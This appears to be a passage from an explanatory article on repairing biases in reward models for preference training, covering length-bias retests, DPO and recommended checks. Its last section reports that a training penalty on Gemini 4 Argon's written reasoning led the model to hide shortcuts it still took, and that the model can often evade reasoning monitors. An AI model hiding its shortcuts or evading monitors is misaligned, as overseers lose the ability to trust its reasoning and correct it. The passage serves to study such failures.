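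The four cases differ only in the reference policy, so a test that uses the reference policy's own answers provides more information. With enough of these answers, labeled for quality and traits, a developer could in principle weight each one by exp(reward/β) and estimate the outcome without training. But at small β, nearly all the weight falls on a few answers with very high rewards, which the sample may not contain.

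Tests that use only the ranking of answers also cannot detect changes in the scale of the rewards. A repair that shrinks the differences between rewards weakens optimization, just as a larger β would. The resulting policy might look less biased only because it stayed closer to the reference policy. This could matter in practice, since removing a direction generally narrowed the gap between the rewards of good and bad answers in Fein and colleagues' tests.

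The second theorem is more encouraging, because it proves that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring the true quality and unwanted traits of both policies' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which are based on those measurements. The theorem shows what to measure, but the developer still needs a good measure of true quality and a complete list of unwanted traits.

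### Testing published repairs again

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference training, and none reported enough to show that its repair fully succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own retest. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other traits to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen either did not measure the repair's effect on policy quality or did not separate that effect from those of other changes. A few tracked length or refusals as possible side effects, but none measured how confident the trained policy's answers were.

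The repairs may still have worked. A policy can be better overall even if one unmeasured trait has become worse, and many developers would accept that trade-off. The survey shows that the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether a repair had no side effects, made such a trade-off, or did harm that the chosen measure of quality missed.

The retest compared two repairs for length bias on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. The first removes the length direction. The second, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length across all the answers in a dataset, then subtracts the prediction from each answer's reward. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, and each reward model picked the best answer to each prompt before and after each repair.

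The curve method reduced the correlation between length and reward across all answers, the usual measure of length bias, from 0.32 to 0.04 on average. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and the results for those comparisons were different. The length-adjusted win rates in the table compare the answers chosen after a repair with those chosen before it, so 50% means no change in quality.

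| Reward model | Correlation before | After removing the direction | After subtracting the curve | Win rate, direction | Win rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | +0.13 | +0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
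| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | +0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The curve method left three of the five reward models favoring short answers more strongly than they had favored long ones. This is probably because the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. If reward rises by 1 point per 100 words across the whole dataset but by only 0.2 points among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the overall trend leaves a penalty of 0.8 points per 100 words.

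On school math problems, the curve method produced the opposite error. All five reward models favored longer solutions after the correction, and for the four newer ones the link between length and score was stronger than before. When AllenAI's model chose among 64 solutions, it picked a correct one 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after it.

Removing the direction did better on average, but the evidence is modest. It improved the win rate for four reward models and lowered it for AllenAI's by more than the curve method did. Average accuracy on the math problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of this gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy for the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's. They used a single setting of the curve method for all five models, as its original implementation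 does, without tuning it.

The retest did not measure traits other than length, so it can't show whether the drops in quality came from overcorrection or from bias substitution.

DPO shows a similar gap between results on fixed test data and results on a policy's own answers. Park and colleagues (2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that ordinary DPO's implicit reward was only weakly related to length on the preference data but substantially related to it on the trained policy's answers. Adding a length penalty to DPO made answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19–37% of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own answers.

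### What should developers check?

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks after a repair:

- Run best-of-N or a short training run with both the original and the repaired reward. Compare the quality of the two sets of answers, along with at least their length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
- Repeat the comparison with a reference policy from a different family of models.
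- Report how widely the rewards are spread before and after the repair, since this affects how strongly training optimizes.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the repair. If one of them improves quality, the original version was too strong. If none does, the trait probably carried useful information that the repair removed.

They also recommend basing the correction on more than one set of answers. A length correction based on a language model's judgements may affect sycophancy differently from one based on people's choices, because language models and people link the two traits differently.

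Best-of-N needs the least compute of these tests, but training can reach answers that best-of-N can't, so a repair that looks safe under best-of-N may still cause problems in training.

These checks cover only the traits that someone measures. Repairing several biases at once does not solve this problem, because optimization can still shift toward an unlisted trait. Developers could use the automatic search by Wang and colleagues to find candidate biases for each reward model, then count those traits in the trained policy's answers. Comparing averages can also miss changes that go in opposite directions on different prompts.

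Direct evidence that repairs can cause bias substitution in language models is still limited. The main experiment used one small policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and one kind of penalty. That penalty was cruder than many published repairs because it subtracted the same amount of reward for every token, whether padding or useful detail. A larger model, or a repair that targeted only padding, might not lose accuracy in the same way.

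### A penalty on written reasoning

Google described a related failure in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad behavior. In one training run, Google penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

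In the length experiment, penalizing one trait affected others. Google instead penalized the model for mentioning a shortcut, so the model could stop mentioning the shortcut and still take it. A penalty on agreement could fail in the same way if its detector recognized only explicit agreement, since a policy could avoid the penalty by implying that the user was right.

Hidden shortcuts are a greater problem for developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the Gemini 4 safety report, notes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor that reads this reasoning, but doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. Google cites the accidental penalty as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.
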